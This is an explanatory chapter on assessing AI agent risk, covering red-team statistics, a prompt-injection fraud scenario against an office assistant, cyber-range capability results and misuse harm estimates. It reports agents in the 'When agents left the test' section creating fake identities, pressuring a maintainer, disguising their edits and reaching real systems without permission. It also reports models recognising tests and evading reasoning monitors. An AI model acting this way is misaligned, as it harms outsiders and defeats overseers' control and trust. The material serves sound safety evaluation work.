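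| Trials without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The true rate could be zero, but it could also be close to the bound, and even a low rate makes failure likely over enough actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that with a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent taking 1,000 unattended actions would fail five times on average and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

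The bound also assumes the trials are independent. If the 250 scenarios are 25 situations reworded ten times each, they may provide little more information than 25 trials, which would raise the bound to 11.3%. X-AgentRed's later scenarios build on its earlier ones, so they aren't independent either.

Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to scenarios like those in the sample. A team that never tests `fetch_page` with `share_file` learns nothing about that pair from 250 clean runs of other tools. Dividing the scenarios equally among the ten pairs of tools would give each pair only 25 trials and a bound of 11.3%. For a small system, the team can concentrate its trials on the pairs that the calculation marked as unsafe.

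A clean result is more informative if the test would probably have exposed a dangerous system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how often a test finds harm in a dangerous system and in an acceptable one. If a test would find harm 90% of the time in the dangerous system and 10% of the time in the acceptable one, a clean result is nine times as likely from the acceptable system, so it multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the test would find harm 90% of the time in both, a clean result doesn't change those odds. Kaur therefore argues that the attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a test's value.

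For the office assistant, the red team could run the same scenarios on a copy with a known weakness, such as a version that obeys any instruction it finds in an email. If the team doesn't get the weakened copy to cause harm, it has little reason to trust a clean result from the real one.

A red-teaming result also covers only the period of the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no amount of testing beforehand can rule out an attacker who does nothing until the system has passed.

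### Recording what an outsider influenced

A red team that finds harm has to describe it in a way that helps someone fix it. Companies already hire penetration testers, who try to break into a system and report how they did it. They usually prove success by showing unauthorised access, such as a stolen file or an administrator's account. The fraudster who sends the office assistant false bank details obtains neither. The mailbox is supposed to accept email from strangers, and the assistant is supposed to read it.

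*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) proposed that such an attack should count as penetration. Under its definition, testers succeed if they show that an adversary with realistic access can make the AI violate one of the system's objectives. The company must state specific objectives before the test, so "The assistant should be trustworthy" would be too vague. Testers then work out which of the AI's behaviours affect each objective, what an adversary can influence, and what would count as failure.

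Their reporting form has nine entries. A report on the false bank details might look like this.

| Entry | Office assistant |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider can email employees but has no account and can't change the assistant's instructions |
| Objective | The assistant never describes new bank details as confirmed on the strength of an email alone |
| What the adversary can influence | The text of emails that `search_mail` returns |
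| Scenario | The outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and an employee asks for the morning summary |
| Behaviour to record | What the summary says about the bank details |
| Violation | The summary describes the change as confirmed |
| Reproducibility | The number of runs and violations, the model version, the assistant's instructions and the mailbox contents |
| Impact | The company pays its next invoice to the fraudster |
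| Remedy | Show the original email beside any change of payment details, and have staff phone the supplier on a known number |

The testers should also run the scenario without the hidden instructions. If the assistant still describes the change as confirmed, the hidden text isn't the cause, and a filter that removes such text won't solve the problem.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five possible results:

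- *Confirmed penetration:* the adversary can cause behaviour that violates an objective.
- *Conditional penetration:* this happens only with particular settings, permissions or other conditions.
- *Behavioural susceptibility:* the adversary can change the AI's behaviour, but not enough to violate an objective.
- *Non-security model failure:* the AI behaves wrongly, but the testers have found no realistic way for an adversary to cause it.
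- *No observed penetration:* the tested scenarios didn't produce a violation, which doesn't show that the system is secure.

The proposal covers both questions in one report. The section on what an adversary can influence draws on the inventory of what the system can read, and the sections on the threat model and impact draw on thinking about misusers. The worked example is a hypothetical assistant for a security team, and the paper reports no trials, so there is no evidence yet that these reports lead to better fixes.

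Its definition also leaves out accidents. If an employee asks for the March figures and the assistant attaches the payroll file, no adversary is involved, so the result is a "non-security model failure" and may go to the people who handle model quality. X-AgentRed would count the same run as harmful. The company loses the payroll file whether the cause is an accident or an attack, so the team should record both in the same list and note whether anyone caused the harm deliberately.

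## Measuring what the underlying model can do

A red-team result applies to the model the office assistant used during the test. If the company later switches to a stronger model and the five tools keep their permissions, the inventory of what the system can reach and the table of unsafe pairs stay the same. The assistant may still become more dangerous, because a more skilled model can do more with the same tools.

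### Why skill matters when the tools stay the same

Suppose `read_file` has a bug that lets a carefully written file path open files outside the company's file store. Huang and colleagues found a similar flaw in Anthropic's server for Git. With a weak model, an attacker who plants an email has to know about the bug and spell out the path. A model that is good at finding software flaws might work out the path from a few error messages, so a less skilled attacker could carry out the same misuse case just by asking for the file.

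Skill also affects whether a model can complete a long attack. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step attack in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 90% of them, so a modest improvement on single steps can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. A lack of skill may partly explain why Magistral Small had the lowest attack success rate in the STAC tests.

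A stronger model may be better at resisting planted instructions, as Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, so it isn't more dangerous in every respect. A team therefore needs to know both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A *capability evaluation* measures what it can do. It relies on *elicitation*, in which testers try hard to draw out the model's best performance, for example with better prompts, extra tools, more computation or further training.

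### From puzzles to simulated networks

Cybersecurity suits capability evaluations because success is easy to check. In a *capture-the-flag* puzzle, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The model succeeds only if it returns the correct flag.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured their hacking skills since 2023. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to a limited group. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model could use up to 50 million *tokens* per run, which are the pieces of text, typically a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes.

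Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, whereas an attacker taking over a company's network must combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model must take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial scouting to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

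Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three successful attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, a little over half of the task.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the failure gave little information about its skill with those systems.

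AISI later received a newer *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so a gap of three or more successes could appear about a quarter of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result strengthens the case for real improvement, since no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

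Some people thought Anthropic had oversold Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support this, because GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. But the fact that a second company had a model with similar skill doesn't mean the skill was small.

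### How AISI estimates the pace

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using its puzzles and similar self-contained tasks instead of the ranges. The calculation has four steps.

1. *Time the tasks.* AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. *Run the models.* Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI records how often it succeeds.
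3. *Find each model's time horizon.* This is the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.
4. *Fit a curve.* AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons.

If the horizon starts at *L*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*L* = *L*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated *d* at 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 under the earlier estimate and 5.9 under the later one.

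Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 80%.

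Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. But both figures describe how fast models improve at particular kinds of task under fixed conditions. AISI deliberately sets a low token limit because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The horizons therefore understate what the models can do with a larger token budget.

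### The newest models

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. In the earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the new range has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find a way through that the designers didn't know about.

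Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The table puts them beside the earlier results.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
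| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this range, which puts its success rate there above about 78%, with 95% confidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median takeover took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was its fastest run, which cost about $50.

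Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This matters for threat modelling because a list of known attack techniques can't include one that a model works out during the attack.

No comparable result exists for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy later. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 was better at discovering vulnerabilities and less likely to escape from sandboxes.

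Real products are still harder to attack than ranges. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's makers. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, "Elite". On Irregular's multi-step attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, versus 27% for the comparison model. Either the Zero Energy result or the unsolved challenges alone would give a misleading estimate of how reliably the model can break into real systems, too high in the first case and too low in the second.

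### What affects a score

The computing budget has a large effect on measured capability. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, 40 times the limit in its time-horizon tests, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. An attacker with more money could go further. The software around the model also affects results, and AISI's time-horizon tests use a simple version that holds scores down.

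Failure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A capable model can also fail by chance. One that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 25.9%, by the same calculation as for ten clean red-team trials. An attacker may be able to keep trying, and a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

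That last figure assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. AISI's range The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert. Its Zero Energy range had automated security controls but no security team to respond to an attack. The results don't show whether either Astra model could stay hidden on a network where people investigate alerts.

Thesis9 reports that a configuration mistake in Zero Energy let the models reach more internal systems than AISI had planned, although they still had no login details. AISI treats the result as if the attacker had started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI will test breaking in from outside and moving around inside separately. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so a model had fewer ways in but also less to search.

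AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for a network like Zero Energy, because more effort could only improve the models' results there. But the models might do worse against a company with a good security team.

Models can score higher on tests that use old material. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI built a second version from flaws published in the previous three months. The model scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Familiarity with the older flaws may explain some of the 61-point gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

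Finally, a score may describe a version of a model that the public can't use. AISI tested a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Claude Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with added limits on what users can do. A hacking score for Mythos 5 therefore shows what Fable 5 might do if someone got past its safeguards, not what it will do when asked.

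### When agents left the test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a July evaluation of 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber ranges. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations outside the evaluation.

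Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it left behind.

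The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped the runs within an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier, so the quick response is stronger evidence that AISI handled the alert well than that it monitored the test well.

The agents were trying to solve the range, and no one had told them to deceive anybody. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits, which may have encouraged it to look outside them. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't explicitly forbidden them to use the internet against outsiders or to manipulate people, because this hadn't seemed necessary before. It now requires a positive reason for internet access and is adding monitoring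 that can block actions during a test.

Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) adds that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests over the summer. In most cases the models used basic methods, such as exposed login details, so a persistent model with a connection to the outside world didn't need great skill.

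The misuse question fits these incidents poorly because nobody misused the model. The testers wanted it to solve a puzzle, and it used harmful means. On a smaller scale, if the assistant can't open a file that an employee has asked for, it might use `send_mail` to persuade a colleague to share it. The capability question covers this case, because its entries include the assistant's ability to send any message to anyone in the employee's name.

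### Models that recognise a test

AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed the scenario was fictional. Later results are uncertain for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. Better training might have changed the models, or the models might have recognised that they were being tested.

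Models sometimes reason about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term *verbalized metagaming* for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

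A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so the 41.1% isn't the share of results that are wrong. Test recognition weakens evidence that a model is unable or unwilling to do harm, because a model that recognises a test could fail deliberately, or behave well only because it expects someone to check. It leaves evidence of ability largely intact, since a model that took over Zero Energy has the skill to do so whether or not it knew the network was a simulation. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, as revised in September, makes the related concession that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

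### How developers tie safeguards to scores

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of skill. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cybersecurity that matter here, High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions without step-by-step human help:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks.
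- It can devise a new attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. GPT-6 Astra was the first model rated Critical, and the two GPT-6.2 models are also rated Critical. AISI treats the Zero Energy range as evidence for the Critical rating, mainly because the models met the second condition there. The range provides less support for the first condition, which concerns many real systems, and Irregular's unsolved challenges suggest that GPT-6 Astra's ability to find new flaws still had limits. The rating doesn't depend on the first condition, because meeting either one is enough.

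The higher rating brought stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its saved versions and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also has a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Only approved security users can get it, through a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI still monitors their use.

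Anthropic moved away from yes-or-no thresholds in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026. According to Section 2 of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the new version gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk, and Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. Anthropic still bases its safeguards on measured skill. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Anthropic hadn't optimised Sonnet 5 for hacking, and thinks its cyber skill probably came from its general ability. A company that chooses a model only for its writing or programming can therefore also get hacking skill it didn't want.

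An overall assessment can also consider behaviour that a skill threshold would miss. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The incidents had made the company less certain how its models would behave, which a hacking score doesn't measure. But outsiders can check a stated threshold against a test result more easily than they can check a company's general judgement. In both systems, the developer decides what counts as safe enough for its own model.

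### Reading an evaluation before changing models

Suppose the company wants to move the office assistant from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. The team should first check whether the published score was measured on the version it will use, including the same checkpoint and safeguards. Safeguards can change a lot between versions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, although Anthropic considers its protection equally strong. If the team relies on a model's refusals to stop certain requests, it needs to test those requests again.

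The next step is to compare the test environment with the team's own system. A model in a cyber range can build and run software. The office assistant can't run code, so it can't use most of the skill that Zero Energy measured unless one of its five tools has a flaw. A coding assistant with a command line and internet access is much closer to the range, so the score is more relevant to it.

Because of the change, the team should also recheck the parts of its threat model that relied on the old model's limitations. For example, `search_mail` might use a login that can delete messages, which the team might have left alone because exploiting it seemed too difficult. The team might have given the bug in `read_file` a low priority for the same reason. Zero Energy is a good reason to remove the permission and fix the bug before the new model arrives, even though the result doesn't show how likely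 anyone is to attack this company.

Evaluations of hacking skill give the team almost no information about ordinary mistakes, such as attaching the payroll file when someone asks for the March figures. To check for those, the team can run its existing red-team scenarios on both models and compare the results. Some scenarios should give the assistant no permitted way to complete the task, because AISI's agents caused trouble while looking for a way around an obstacle.

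Switching to a cheaper, less capable model doesn't justify restoring the permissions. A low score may reflect a small test budget or weak elicitation, and the vendor may later supply a more capable checkpoint under the same name.

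## Estimating who would misuse the system and how much harm would follow

A test result such as GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of Zero Energy doesn't show how many people would use that skill against a particular company, or what the company would lose if they succeeded. A team has to estimate both to judge how much harm is likely. It also has to estimate how much of that harm would have happened without the system, since criminals defrauded companies by email before AI assistants existed.

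### Threat profiles and marginal risk

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), numbered AI 800-1, is a draft set of voluntary guidelines for this kind of estimate. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and separate from Britain's AISI. A *dual-use* model is one that people could use for ordinary work or for serious harm, such as hacking or building weapons. The guidelines mainly address the companies that train such models but also cover people who build applications on them.

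The work begins with *threat profiles*, which describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model's capabilities affect each task, and the harm that would follow. A profile resembles a misuse case but also links each step to something the model can do. One capability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a government would use automated bug-finding differently.

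The table below shows a possible chain of tasks for the fraudster who sends the office assistant false bank details. The fraudster may also have an AI model, so the table lists that model's help separately from the assistant's.

| Task | Help from the fraudster's own AI model | Help from the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who supplies the company | Searches public sources quickly | None |
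| Write a convincing email from a supplier | Imitates the right style and language | None |
| Make an employee believe the new details | Drafts answers to any questions | Describes the change as confirmed, if the hidden instructions work |
| Collect the money and move it before anyone notices | Little | None |

If a fraud requires four tasks, a fraudster who can't do the last one gains nothing from help with the other three. The U.S. AI Safety Institute makes the same point about weapons, where a lack of physical materials and infrastructure may limit an attacker more than a lack of knowledge.

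For each profile, the team estimates how likely the harm is and how large it would be. It then works out the *marginal risk*, which is the harm the system adds beyond what people could do without it. The employee leaving for a competitor could send the price lists by hand, so the assistant's marginal risk there may be small even if the loss is large. The supplier who hides instructions on its price page needs an assistant to read them, so all the harm from that attack is marginal unless the supplier would have found another way to see the quotes.

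### The draft's status and its critics

A team can borrow methods from the second draft of NIST's guidelines on misuse risk, but the draft isn't a finished standard. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the draft on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives the draft's status as "processing consultation" since 15 March and lists no final version. The draft also cites an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after the draft's release.

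Commenters disagreed more about how developers should use risk estimates than about whether to estimate risk. Schuett, Williams and colleagues responded to the first draft, from July 2024, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, arguing that developers shouldn't decide whether to release a model by comparing a risk estimate with a fixed limit. They wanted NIST to include thresholds based on what a model can do, and to explain how developers should make and validate their estimates. The wide ranges in later research support their caution about fixed limits.

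The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also on the first draft, asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the second draft let developers rely entirely on their own employees, who have an interest in the outcome. It recommended independent experts, including social scientists, because a profile depends on how criminals behave as well as on what a model can do. It also warned that monitoring for misuse could expose users' private conversations. For the office assistant, monitoring would mean reading employees' requests.

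NIST partly met the request for an estimation method. Its second draft has an appendix on cyberattacks that explains how AI could change the amount of harm.

### The harm formula

A simple model of yearly harm has four terms:

expected yearly harm = misusers × attempts per misuser × chance of success × damage per success

The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three ways a model could raise the first three terms. *Accessibility* lets more people attempt an attack, *automation* lets each of them make more attempts, and *attainment* makes each attempt more likely to succeed. AI could also raise the fourth term by helping attackers reach richer victims.

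In the institute's example of automation, a model takes over a task that uses 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then needs only 80% as much time, so the attacker can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attempts, and harm rises by 25% if nothing else changes.

The figures in this example of fraud using false bank details are invented. Suppose 40 fraudsters each target the company five times a year, and each success costs it $50,000. Suppose also that 2% of attempts succeed when employees read the emails themselves, and 6% when the assistant summarises them.

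| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes | Yearly harm | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 4 | $200,000 | None |
| Assistant | 200 | 6% | 12 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Assistant, and attempts double | 400 | 6% | 24 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Assistant, attempts double, extra attempts are weaker | 400 | 5% | 20 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

In the third row, fraudsters notice that the attack has become easier and attempt it twice as often. This doubles the total harm, but the marginal harm becomes two and a half times as large because the harm without the assistant is still $200,000. The team can't estimate the two effects separately and add them, because the higher success rate alone would add $400,000 and the extra attempts alone would add $200,000, but together they add $1,000,000.

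The last row allows for diminishing returns from extra attempts, since the institute warns that each new target may be harder to compromise than the previous average. It also warns that cheaper attacks may attract more attackers, which would raise the first term as well.

A team could also underestimate the assistant's effect by changing the baseline at every upgrade. Suppose four successive versions raise the success rate from 2% to 3%, 4%, 5% and then 6%. Each version adds only $100,000 of yearly harm over the one before it, which might seem acceptable every time, but the fourth adds $400,000 compared with having no assistant. Under the guidelines, developers should count existing models among the tools attackers already have. This is reasonable for judging one release but can hide the accumulated harm, so the team should also keep a fixed baseline.

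### How wrong the answer could be

Multiplying uncertain figures makes the result more uncertain than any of them. Suppose each of the four terms could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If all four errors were in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is roughly a factor of 2^√4, or four. The $600,000 estimate would then range from $150,000 to $2.4 million.

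Comparisons are more dependable. The number of fraudsters and the damage per success are the same with and without the assistant, so mistakes in estimating them don't affect the conclusion that harm triples. If the number of attempts also stays the same, that conclusion depends only on the two success rates.

The company could measure those rates by sending harmless imitations of the fraud to its own staff, some of whom read their mail through the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 6%, it would need about 375 trials in each group. A small pilot would probably show no clear difference even if the assistant had tripled the risk.

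For rare disasters, the institute suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in its likelihood. If a system raises the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 0.1% to 0.3%, its marginal harm is $200,000 a year. Most years would pass without such a loss, so experience is little help in choosing the percentages.

### Which stages of an attack AI makes cheaper

Researchers have tried to replace invented figures with evidence, mostly for cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) started from the cost of an attack. They argue that some attacks are rare because one or two stages need expensive experts, so AI would increase the danger most by making those stages cheap.

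Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown software flaws. To find the expensive stages of an attack, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to study 13 major attacks since 2010, such as Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, the experts estimated how many days a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, and what the equipment would cost. The researchers valued the time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a *bottleneck* if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

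| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 of 13 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malware or other means of attack | 9 of 13 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 of 13 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to make it run | 4 of 13 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 of 13 | 3.2% |
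| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 of 13 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, destroys or disrupts | 5 of 13 | 17.6% |

These cost shares can help estimate the attempts term. If AI eliminated the cost of weaponization and attackers spent the savings on further attacks, they could launch 1 ÷ (1 − 0.359) = 1.56 times as many. Eliminating the cost of command and control would allow only 7% more. These are upper limits, because AI rarely removes a cost entirely and attackers may have other constraints.

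The shares are rough because one or two experts reviewed each attack and a single case can change an average considerably. Without SolarWinds, for example, the share for the final stage falls from 17.6% to 11.0%. All 13 attacks were also famous and severe, so the costs may be very different for someone sending false invoices.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks. It solved 11, and they concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The later results on Zero Energy have made that conclusion out of date. The cost shares are still useful as a baseline because they describe attacks without AI.

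### From benchmark scores to estimated harm

How much easier AI makes each stage of an attack is only part of the formula. The research group SaferAI has tried to estimate the other parts by asking experts what an AI system's test score would mean for a real attack.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study about a hypothetical criminal gang attacking a large American company. Cybersecurity experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of creating working malware if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

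Professional forecasters provided the starting figure of 25% without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. They disagreed widely. Only seven people answered every question, they had 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The pilot shows the method is workable, but its percentages are weak evidence.

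*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Its models use the same four terms as the harm formula. Each term is first estimated without AI, with the chance of success broken into steps. Every figure is then re-estimated for attackers whose AI could solve particular benchmark tasks. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a range of possible harm.

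Their published example concerns skilled gangs that break into medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the most likely values are 10 gangs making 200 attempts each a year. Nine technical steps are uncertain, and their most likely chances of success range between 50% for running malicious code and 90% for collecting the data. Multiplying these nine values gives 6.4%, or about 128 successful attacks a year, of which roughly 30% would lead to a payment.

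If AI raised the chance of success at each of nine steps by a tenth of its value, the overall chance would rise by a factor of 1.1⁹, or about 2.4.

The quantities in this arithmetic are hard to estimate. The researchers' range is 1 to 40 gangs making 75 to 500 attempts each, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. They reached the figure of 200 by weighing three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. One published count, 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, works out to about 160,000 for each person they assumed was taking part. Such counts probably include every phishing email or automated scan. A team has to define an attempt before it can estimate how many there are or how likely one is to succeed.

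In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it, and it rose most for amateur phishing. No single term explained the increases in every scenario, so a team that considers only the success rate could miss much of the change. The estimated harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to clumsy AI tools hindering skilled attackers and partly to a flaw in how they made the estimates.

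The flaw came from using a language model to simulate experts. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in the ransomware example, but for the other eight scenarios the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the model's, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

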